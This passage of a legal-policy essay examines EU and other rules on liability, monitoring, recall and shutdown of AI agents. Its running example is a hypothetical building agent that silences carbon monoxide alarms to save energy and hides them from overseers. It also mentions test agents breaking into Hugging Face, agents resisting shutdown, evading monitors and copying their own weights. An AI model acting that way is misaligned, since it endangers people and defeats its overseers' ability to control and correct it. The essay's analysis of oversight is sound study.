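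The provider might object to the last of these claims because the preamble explains the rule on missing updates mainly in terms of cybersecurity, and an agent that silences an alarm has not necessarily been hacked. But the article itself refers to updates needed "to maintain safety", without limiting them to security patches.

The Directive does not require the provider to update anything, and the preamble expressly rules out such an obligation. But the Directive makes the provider liable if the lack of an update leaves the product defective and someone is harmed. The preamble also excuses a manufacturer if the owner failed to install a safety update that the manufacturer supplied. That will rarely help the provider of a hosted agent, because the provider installs most updates itself.

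The tenant would not have to prove that the provider knew about the silenced alarms, but the three reports would still help. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant fails to comply. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The tenant would not have to explain how the model works, though the provider could try to rebut the presumption.

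Under other provisions, the provider cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the tenant, and the building manager's carelessness would not reduce the award. If one company supplied a defective model and another built it into the agent, the tenant could claim the full amount from either.

### Which losses count

Strict liability under the Directive protects individuals rather than companies and covers only certain kinds of damage. Many things that can go wrong with an agent fall outside it.

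| Loss caused by a defective agent | Recoverable under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A tenant's poisoning, with medical costs and lost wages | Yes |
| Psychological harm that doctors recognise | Yes |
| Fire damage to a person's laptop, used for both work and private life | Yes |
| The cost of restoring a family's deleted photographs | Yes |
| A business's deleted customer records | No |
| Stock that a shop's agent gives away | No |
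| A privacy breach with no other damage | No |

National law determines whether the tenant can also recover for pain and suffering. People can still claim for excluded losses under other rules, such as contract or negligence, but without the Directive's advantages.

For agents that shop, trade or make payments, the Directive's largest gap is that it does not cover pure financial loss. ActuIA cites the American bank JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear any losses themselves. If the agent emptied an account without injuring anyone or damaging property or private data, the Directive would not cover the customer's loss.

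Claims also expire, usually ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge. A substantial modification starts a new period. Izquierdo Grau thinks a fixed period is rather poorly suited to a product that keeps learning, but concedes that ten years may be long enough because technology quickly becomes obsolete.

### National laws at the deadline

EU countries must write the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many started late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

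Germany's parliament passed its law implementing the Directive on October 8 and published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria closed a consultation on its draft in November, but five days before the deadline its government had not sent a bill to parliament. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

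National laws will still differ in places after every EU country has adopted the new product liability rules. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, found that most of the countries with published bills were keeping the development risks defence, though Finland's draft leaves it out. This defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

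The old rules continue to apply to products placed on the market before December 9. However, the preamble treats a product as newly made available if an update or continued learning has substantially modified it, so a provider that gives an older agent major new powers in 2027 may bring it under the new rules.

### Duties to act before anyone sues

Two other EU laws require companies to act on a danger, not only to pay for the harm it causes. The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 to products that consumers use or are likely to use. Manufacturers must investigate complaints and keep a register of them. If a manufacturer has reason to believe that its product is dangerous, it must immediately correct the problem (by withdrawing or recalling the product if appropriate), warn consumers and notify the authorities.

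Under the Regulation, a company that recalls a product must offer consumers an effective remedy free of charge. Consumers can normally choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. This is considerably more than German tort law gave the insurance fund in the care-bed ruling, which left the fund to pay for repairs.

The Regulation would be hard to apply to the building agent, which is a professional tool that businesses buy. It would better fit an agent that runs the heating in a private home, at least if that agent comes with a physical device. The Regulation also defines a recall as a measure to get a product back from consumers, and they cannot return a hosted agent.

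The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements. Its reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Most of its other requirements will follow in December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of a severe security incident, or of attackers exploiting a weakness in its product, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also tell affected users.

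These short deadlines show that legislators can expect a company to act within a day of learning about a danger. But the Act deals with security, and an agent may silence an alarm to save energy without any attacker or security incident. The Act also covers remote services mainly when they support a product, so an agent offered only as an online service may fall outside it.

A breach of either law could also strengthen a claim for compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The presumption concerns the product's own safety, so a late report to the authorities would not necessarily trigger it.

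### Makers who give up control

If a developer's duties last only as long as its control, it could escape them by publishing its model's weights. Developers would then have the lightest duties for the models that are hardest to correct, and careful companies that keep their models on their own servers would be worse off.

The Directive limits this escape. A developer that places an open-weight model on the market remains liable for defects present at release, and a court could find that safeguards which users can easily remove were inadequate from the start. The Directive excludes free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services may struggle to rely on this exclusion. A business that builds free software into an agent it sells is liable for defects in that software.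 An injured person could then sue that business, though it might be a small firm that understands the model much less well than its developer does.

The law on later updates is less clear. A developer that can publish corrected weights seems to have the "ability to supply" updates, but the preamble excuses manufacturers when installation is beyond their control. Courts may well expect the developer to publish a fix but not hold it responsible for every old copy.

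Smith expected liability to push companies in the opposite direction. Companies unsure what they might owe could seek more information and control, since a company that can watch and repair its products can prevent some of the harm that leads to lawsuits. The Directive has not begun to apply, so nobody can yet test this prediction on it. Liability may also matter less to developers than the fees and secrecy they get from hosting.

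Negligence law offers another answer to the objection, because a court can examine the decision to publish weights. Before giving up control for good, a reasonable developer would ask what it could do if users later reported that the model silenced safety alarms. If it could do very little, it has a reason to test more thoroughly or to keep the model on its own servers.

### Updates that cause harm

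Companies have misused or mishandled remote control. Smith's 2013 draft cites a 2007 Apple update that disabled iPhones whose owners had unlocked them without permission. In 2009 Amazon deleted unauthorised editions of several books, including George Orwell's *1984*, from customers' Kindles, and later in effect admitted that this was a bad idea. A bad update to an agent could do more damage. For example, a hasty patch that cut the building agent off from the alarms might also stop it from increasing ventilation when an alarm sounded.

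Under the European Union's Directive, a provider can be liable for a defective update as well as a missing one, so it has a reason to test its patches. If it leaves a dangerous agent running and a tenant is poisoned, it has to compensate the tenant. But if it shuts down the agent in all 400 buildings as a precaution, the Directive does not require it to compensate the owners for their higher energy bills, because these are purely financial losses. The owners would have to rely on their contracts. Providers may therefore shut down agents too readily, which could be a serious problem for customers who depend on them.

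The German cases suggest a more measured response that depends on the danger and on what users can do to protect themselves. On day 34, that would point to running a quick test, then removing the building agent's access to alarm controls while letting it keep saving energy. A complete shutdown would make sense if the provider could not separate the two functions.

### The dispute over new liability rules

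In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whose claims depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, it would also have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

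Incidents involving AI agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, reopened the question. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, the Socialist member Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability law that also covered the testing and development of AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

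Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on loosening the AI Act, replied that the Act already gave Europe a full rulebook and that parts of it were not yet in force. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had also said the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. But Axel Voss, another centre-right member, has joined those who see gaps in the law and has criticised how the Commission enforces the Act.

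Kokalari's reply does not really answer the complaint about compensation, because the AI Act sets rules for companies and lets authorities enforce them but does not give injured people a claim for damages. Van Sparrentak also identifies a real gap around testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not on the market, and the victim was a company, so the Product Liability Directive would probably not have covered its losses.

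Reviving the 2022 proposal would fill only part of that gap. The proposal would have made it easier to prove that a company had broken an existing duty, but it would not have created a duty to monitor an agent or switch it off. A claimant would still have needed to find that duty in another law, such as the AI Act or national rules like Germany's.

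## The view that providers and deployers should share a statutory duty

The AI Act requires companies to monitor certain AI systems after release and to stop dangerous ones, whether or not anyone sues. It is the fullest statutory attempt so far to divide this work between the provider, the deployer and the market surveillance authority. The argument for dividing it is that none of the three can do the whole job. A deployer such as a building manager sees what the agent does each day but cannot retrain it. The provider can change the agent but may not know what it is doing in a particular building. The authority can give orders to both but depends heavily on what they report.

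The Act's strictest duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk, and lawmakers postponed many of those duties in July 2026. Suppose for now that the building agent is high-risk and that all the duties already apply.

### From the first silenced alarm to an official order

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, before release, so that people can oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For the building agent, the provider would have to decide in advance what a safe state is. Switching everything off might stop the ventilation too, so the building would presumably have to run without the agent on its ordinary controls, with every alarm back on.

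*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires deployers to monitor the agent once it is in use, according to the provider's instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use.

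This duty can apply before anyone is hurt. Article 79, as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*, takes its definition of risk from general EU product law, which covers products that could harm people's health or safety to an unreasonable degree. An agent that silences a ventilation alarm to save energy would probably qualify. The manager who reported it on day 20 would therefore have had to suspend it at about that time. The other managers would have had to act only once they had reason to suspect a problem.

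Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. This duty resembles the German duty to monitor, but an authority can enforce it before anyone is harmed. After the report on day 20, the provider would have a strong reason to search its records for silenced alarms in the other buildings.

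Under article 20, a provider with reason to consider that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If the provider becomes aware that the system presents a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authority. An agent that hides alarms from the people overseeing it arguably breaches the Act's human oversight requirements, so the provider would have to take corrective action as well as investigate.

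Article 3(16) of the Act defines recall to include disabling a system, so the building agent's provider could recall the agent by cutting off access.

The poisoning on day 48 triggers a further duty, because it is a serious incident. That term covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the outcomes below. Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and sets these outer limits:

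| What happened | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries | 2 days |

The reporting period runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the provider learned of the poisoning on day 48, it would have until day 63 at the latest, or until day 58 if the tenant died. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The silenced alarms in the three earlier reports were not serious incidents, because they had not led to any of these outcomes.

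After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The provider could still issue an emergency patch, but would be wise to preserve the old version and its logs.

The authority then has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. Even without an incident, article 79 requires an authority to evaluate whether a system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system does not comply, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company fails to do enough, the authority can restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system in its own country.

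Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and lets the authority require measures to remove the risk. This could matter a lot for agents, which may pass every required test and then find a harmful way of reaching their goal. Article 83 covers formal failings, such as missing safety markings or documentation. If the provider does not correct them, the authority can restrict the system or have it recalled.

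A provider that fails to take corrective action, or a deployer that fails to suspend a dangerous system, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

On these assumptions, the Act would have required someone to stop using the agent in at least one building from about day 20. Section 10 of the Restatement would probably have required only a warning to customers, and the Product Liability Directive would have given the tenant compensation after the poisoning.

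### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act defines "AI system" but not "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents meet every part of the AI system definition. An agent is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as those on lifts or medical devices. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in the Act's Annex III. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting CVs, scoring exams and credit, and safety components in critical infrastructure.

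The classification therefore depends mainly on what an agent is used for. Nannini and colleagues class an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk. An agent that answers customers and issues refunds is usually not high-risk, unless it contributes to decisions about credit or insurance. A typical coding agent is not high-risk either, even though it may run commands and change software with little supervision, because freedom to act does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

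The building agent is a borderline case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, provides that systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation are not safety components, but that a system is one if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The provider would point out that it sold an energy-saving tool, and an authority would reply that the tool could silence carbon monoxide alarms.

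Even if the authority won that argument, the agent would still have to fall under one of the listed product laws or uses. A safety component of a gas boiler could well qualify. A safety component of a district heating network might count as critical infrastructure, but an agent that manages an ordinary office block probably would not.

If the agent controlled the ventilation machinery, different rules could apply, because the 2026 amendments moved machinery largely out of the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into machinery law by August 2, 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's articles on monitoring and incident reporting, but they need not reflect the deployer's duty to suspend.

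If the building agent is not high-risk, almost none of the duties described above apply. The provider still has to obey the Act's bans and, in some cases, tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act does not require the provider to build in a stop function or monitor the agent, and it does not require the building managers to suspend it.

The authority's position is also weaker. It can evaluate any AI system that it has sufficient reason to think presents a risk, but article 79 allows it to order a correction only if it finds a breach. If a dangerous system complies with the Act, the authority can order action only if the system is high-risk. A recital reproduced by Springlex, an online edition of the Act, confirms that the procedure is meant to be narrow. It lists high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that present a risk and breach the transparency rules. The authority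 might therefore be unable to issue any order under the Act against a dangerous agent that breaks none of the few rules that apply to it, although other product safety laws might still cover the agent.

Free and open-source systems can fall outside the Act entirely. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments in the text, the Act does not apply to these systems unless they are high-risk or come under the bans or transparency rules.

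### What applies now and what has to wait

The July amendments set new dates for three sections of the Act, which cover the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of the companies that make and use those systems. Lawmakers said they changed the dates mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

| Rules | Date of application |
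|---|---|
| Most bans on harmful practices | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers, including article 55 | August 2, 2025 |
| The Commission's powers over those providers, including fines | August 2, 2026 |
| Provider monitoring and incident reports (72 and 73) | August 2, 2026, but only for high-risk systems |
| Authorities' orders (79, 82 and 83) | August 2, 2026 |
| Stop function, corrective action, changes of provider and deployer duties (14, 20, 25 and 26), for uses listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
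| The same duties, for AI in products covered by the listed safety laws | August 2, 2028 |

The rules on monitoring and incident reports have formally applied since August 2026, because lawmakers didn't change their start date. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The amended article 111 also generally exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider could report an incident voluntarily today, but an authority would struggle to punish a provider that didn't report one.

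This exemption could last a long time, because a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Providers of hosted agents change them often, so many will lose the exemption, though some may keep their safety fixes small to preserve it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

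One new duty already applies. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material without significant technical modification, unless they have reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of from reports.

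What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system. The recitals suggest that a provider with effective control over the system, for example through a web interface, could follow up reports of misuse. Under the recitals, authorities should also consider whether a release is open-source. The rule is narrow, but it ties a provider's continuing duty to its control over the system and applies whether or not the system is high-risk.

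The amendments also changed the rules for the provider's monitoring plan. The earlier wording in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* required the Commission to adopt a template by February 2, 2026, through a binding legal act. Under the new wording, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. Lawmakers wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations, but authorities may find it harder to compare plans in different formats.

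The Commission's guidance on incident reports is also late. It was due by August 2, 2025, but the Commission published only a draft for consultation on September 26 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025) and does not appear to have adopted a final version since. The draft excludes incidents involving general-purpose models, which have their own reporting duty (European Commission, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies with both duties to align their reporting processes where possible.

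### A larger role for the AI Office

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls enforcement of the Act a hybrid model. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The July amendments moved more of the work to the AI Office.

The Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also makes the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some systems of the first kind, including those in products covered by EU safety laws and those used in critical infrastructure. They also remain responsible for deployers outside the provider's corporate group.

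The AI Office would normally supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI makes both the model and the agent. HubSpot's agents run on OpenAI's models, so a national authority would supervise the agents while the AI Office supervised the models. Either could supervise the building agent, depending on who made its model.

The Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, including the power to order a withdrawal or recall. It can also inspect a company's premises and order the company to explain its AI system or keep documents. A company that disobeys can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, on top of any fine. If a company offers commitments to comply, the Office can make them binding.

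The arrangement helps with agents built by the companies that make the models, because the same office can examine both if the model caused the agent's misbehaviour. But it may be slow when a national authority notices the problem first. That authority has to send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. If an authority had sent such a request about the building agent on day 20, the tenant could have been poisoned long before the answer was due.

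Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate the division of responsibility between national authorities and the AI Office, which could delay intervention. They also doubt that governments can easily find the technical expertise and money needed for supervision. The amendments require the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, but only within the ordinary EU budget process.

### The separate duties for general-purpose models

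Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the agent and the model are each regulated. A model provider can therefore have duties even if the agent is not high-risk. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk with EU-wide effects, such as a threat to public security. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models.

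Under article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it against cyberattacks. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the provider must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Commission has published a reporting template and says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

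Article 93 allows the Commission, where necessary and appropriate, to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, under article 93(1)(c), restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider and may accept binding commitments.

This power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. Under article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power's legal basis is also public, which Perez found was not true of the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

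It is less clear what recalling a model would mean, because Article 3(16) defines recall only for AI systems. A company could recall a hosted model by ending access to it, but it could only take down the official download of an open-weight model.

Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under Measure 4.2, companies that sign its safety chapter may develop, release or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable or likely to become so soon, the company must take appropriate measures before going ahead. These can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, adding safeguards and assessing the risks again.

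This commitment covers more than released products, so it could in principle apply to test agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. The Code also requires companies to assess systemic risks, including loss of control over a model.

However, each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, within the Code's requirements and subject to the AI Office's supervision. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by article 55 but must show in another way that it complies.

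The Code also sets the deadlines that article 55 lacks. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. A cybersecurity breach can include a model copying its own weights to somewhere outside the company's control.

Commitments like these have little effect unless someone inside the company is responsible for carrying them out, so the Code requires providers to assign responsibility for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and independently checking that the work is effective. It treats this allocation as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

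These rules would give the poisoned tenant only limited help. The provider of the underlying model might have to report the poisoning, but three silenced alarms in office buildings are unlikely to amount to a systemic risk. The model rules are better suited to dangers that could affect many agents at once, such as a model that learns to evade monitoring in any product that uses it.

### Why share the duty

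Supporters of a shared duty can point out that it applies before anyone has been hurt. According to Recital 155, providers should monitor their systems so that they can take corrective action in time and deal with risks from systems that keep learning after release. Under the Act, the building agent's provider would have to look for silenced alarms while a small change could still prevent a poisoning.

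The Act also gives someone close to the danger the power to stop the agent. The manager needs only a reason to consider that the agent may present a risk, and does not have to prove that it is defective, persuade the provider or wait for an authority. By contrast, neither the Product Liability Directive nor section 10 of the Restatement requires a customer to stop using an agent.

When duties are shared, one party can also make up for another's failure. If the manager does nothing, the provider's monitoring may still find the problem. If the provider ignores the manager's report, the authority should still have received it. Under American tort law, by contrast, each company can argue that another was in a better position to prevent the harm.

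Some scholars also think the Act can deal with agents, even though it was written mainly before they became common. Nannini and colleagues argue that it is deliberately neutral about technology and already addresses the main risks of agents in principle. They think providers lack guidance on how to apply it, and found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published none specifically on agents.

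The case for the Act is strongest for systems such as recruitment agents, which are clearly high-risk and have an identifiable provider and deployer. It is weaker when nobody foresaw the agent's misbehaviour or when several companies each control part of the agent.

### Instructions written by the provider

A deployer must monitor a high-risk system based on the provider's instructions, and must suspend it if using it as instructed may present a risk. The provider therefore has considerable influence over what the deployer looks for. If the building agent's provider told managers to check energy use and room temperatures but did not mention alarm settings, a manager could follow the instructions carefully and miss the danger.

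The Act limits this problem by requiring the instructions to describe foreseeable risks and the measures needed for human oversight. But providers often do not foresee goal-directed misbehaviour. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen the existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. The model's provider may know that the model tends to get around obstacles, but the company selling the agent may not know this or may not have told the manager.

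The wording could also let a deployer who ignored the instructions escape the duty to suspend. Suppose a manager gave the agent access to the alarms although the instructions advised against it. The manager could argue that the duty did not apply because the danger did not come from use in accordance with the instructions. A court might avoid this strange result by relying on the manager's separate duty to use the system as instructed, but it would be simpler for the Act to require suspension whenever a deployer has reason to think that continued use is dangerous.

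### Reports without a plan for stopping

The Act requires a deployer to suspend a system that may present a risk, and a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall one that breaches the Act. Neither duty will apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Another criticism, that the Act only requires companies to notify one another, therefore goes too far.

The criticism is fairer if it is about precision. The Act sets deadlines in days for reporting a serious incident, but it requires corrective action only "immediately" and initially lets the provider choose the remedy. After the first report, the building agent's provider might block access to the alarms in all 400 buildings, or it might decide that investigating one building was enough for the time being. An authority could later disagree with the provider's choice, but perhaps only after the poisoning.

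Perez makes a related objection to the stop-button rule. The rule requires a way to interrupt the system but does not specify who may use it, when, or what counts as a safe state. It also leaves unclear how companies should deal with an agent that resists being stopped, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

These gaps also exist outside Europe. Perez examined forty sets of AI rules and guidelines from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could run again.

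Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer to suspend a dangerous system, and article 73 protects evidence during an investigation. But no article sets out how a manager should decide whether a suspended agent is safe to restart. If the provider sends a patch and says it works, the Act does not require an independent test before the manager restarts the agent.

Human oversight raises a more basic difficulty, because companies buy agents largely so that people do not have to watch every step. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's oversight rules poorly suited to systems meant to work mostly on their own. A manager who checks the building agent once a week cannot press a stop button when it silences an alarm, and may simply end up taking the blame. The provider could give the manager a real chance to intervene by making the agent ask for approval before it touches safety equipment.

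### Agents that change after approval

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a defined role. Agents make all three assumptions less reliable, because they can change in use and pass part of a task to another agent.

A substantial modification can require a new assessment of a high-risk system, but changes the provider planned for in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. It can be hard to tell whether an agent has changed beyond what the provider planned. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

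This conclusion is severe because it would keep some agents out of high-risk uses altogether, or at least require providers to restrict the agents' memory and tools so that people could follow what had changed. That may be justified for an agent that controls a gas boiler. It also means that when an agent is hard to monitor, the Act may sometimes prevent a company from selling it for a high-risk use.

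### When another company becomes the provider

Article 25 moves the provider's duties to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A property company could become a provider by using a general office agent to run the safety controls of gas boilers.

The rule makes sense because the property company chose the dangerous use, and the original provider may never have heard of it. The property company can also switch the agent off in its own buildings. But the company would have to monitor the agent, investigate incidents and correct defects, even if the cause lay in a model that it could not inspect or retrain.

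The 2026 amendments are meant to help companies in this position. The original provider must cooperate closely with the new one, supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing and validation. Companies that supply models or other components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider what information and assistance they will give. A company that breaches either duty can now be fined.

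The first of these duties does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use might be enough. The original provider can then refuse to hand over documentation or help with tests, even though the property company has taken on the legal duties of a provider.

Even without the exception, the amended article does not expressly require the original provider to repair the agent or shut it down when the new provider asks. The property company could argue that the "other assistance" the article requires includes this help. It could also negotiate for the help in a contract, but a small company may have little bargaining power with the developer of a major model. If the developer refuses, the property company may be unable to correct the agent and have to take it out of service.

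## The view that public authorities should be able to order a shutdown

When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, OpenAI could have switched the agents off but did not know they were responsible, and Hugging Face had no way to do so itself. Some lawyers and politicians conclude that a public authority should be able to order a shutdown. Such an authority would still have needed a report from Hugging Face before acting, so the power is useful only if the authority has good information.

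The case for letting public authorities order a shutdown rests largely on conflicts of interest. A developer designs the tests for its own model, interprets the results and loses money if the model is shut down. The building agent's provider could look at three silenced alarms and decide in good faith that it needed more data. A building manager has less reason to play down the danger, but can stop the agent in only one building. The tenants bear most of the risk but have no control over the agent.

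Perez compared the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found commitments to delay or withhold a dangerous model, but no plan for halting one that is already running. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its policy. It moved the model into isolated test environments and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued developing the model.

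Supporters of a shutdown power want governments to have powers over AI agents similar to those they already have over other technologies. In March 2019, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order, without needing the consent of Boeing or the airlines. Perez studied 120 incidents involving highly autonomous systems, including driverless cars, robots and software agents, and found that nothing stopped the system in about two-thirds of them.

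### Forty sets of rules

Few of the forty AI laws, principles, technical standards and company policies that Perez surveyed let public authorities order a shutdown. Perez counted a provision as a binding stop requirement if it let an authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out or required a system to be able to halt. Only seven of the forty had such a provision: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law.

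Most of these provisions apply to things like a licence or a service rather than to the AI system itself. Under the Californian act, for example, if a customer modifies a licensed AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out. The system stays available to other customers.

Only three of the seven laws provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. In the EU, the company using the system and its staff have the stop button and the duty to suspend, and no authority can invoke either. Perez classes the authorities' own powers as powers over the market, although a recall under the Act can include disabling a system in use.

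The survey probably understates what authorities can do, because it left out laws on older activities that now involve AI. A Texas law, for example, requires the state to suspend, cancel or restrict a driverless vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is not safe to operate. A building inspector might have powers over ventilation that apply whether or not an AI agent controls it. But there may be no equivalent authority for an agent that works across many industries.

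### Vietnam, Korea and China

Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law in the survey. Under article 12, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system and notifying the authority. Users must record and report the incident. The authority can order a suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary", without having to show that the company has failed to act.

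The weakness of article 12 is that it applies only after a serious incident. For systems already in use when the law took effect, a transitional rule lets the authority order a halt if it finds a risk of serious harm. Oddly, the authority can therefore act earlier against an old agent than against a new one during the transition.

Under Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, even if no incident has occurred. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the government can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so an agency could ask for a shutdown that the company cannot carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across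 central government, with no institution dedicated to using it, would work in a real emergency.

A second Korean act, the Framework Act on AI, came into force in January 2026. It lets the Minister of Science and ICT order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The act mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how such a shutdown might work.

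China uses its measures mainly to control information. Under rules from 2023, a company that finds its generative AI service producing illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. Rules for human-like services, such as AI companions, took effect in July 2026. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan. A large AI company could easily pay that, but an order to stop the service would hurt its business.

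The building agent shows how much depends on the trigger:

| Law | Who can order a halt | Could they have acted on day 34? |
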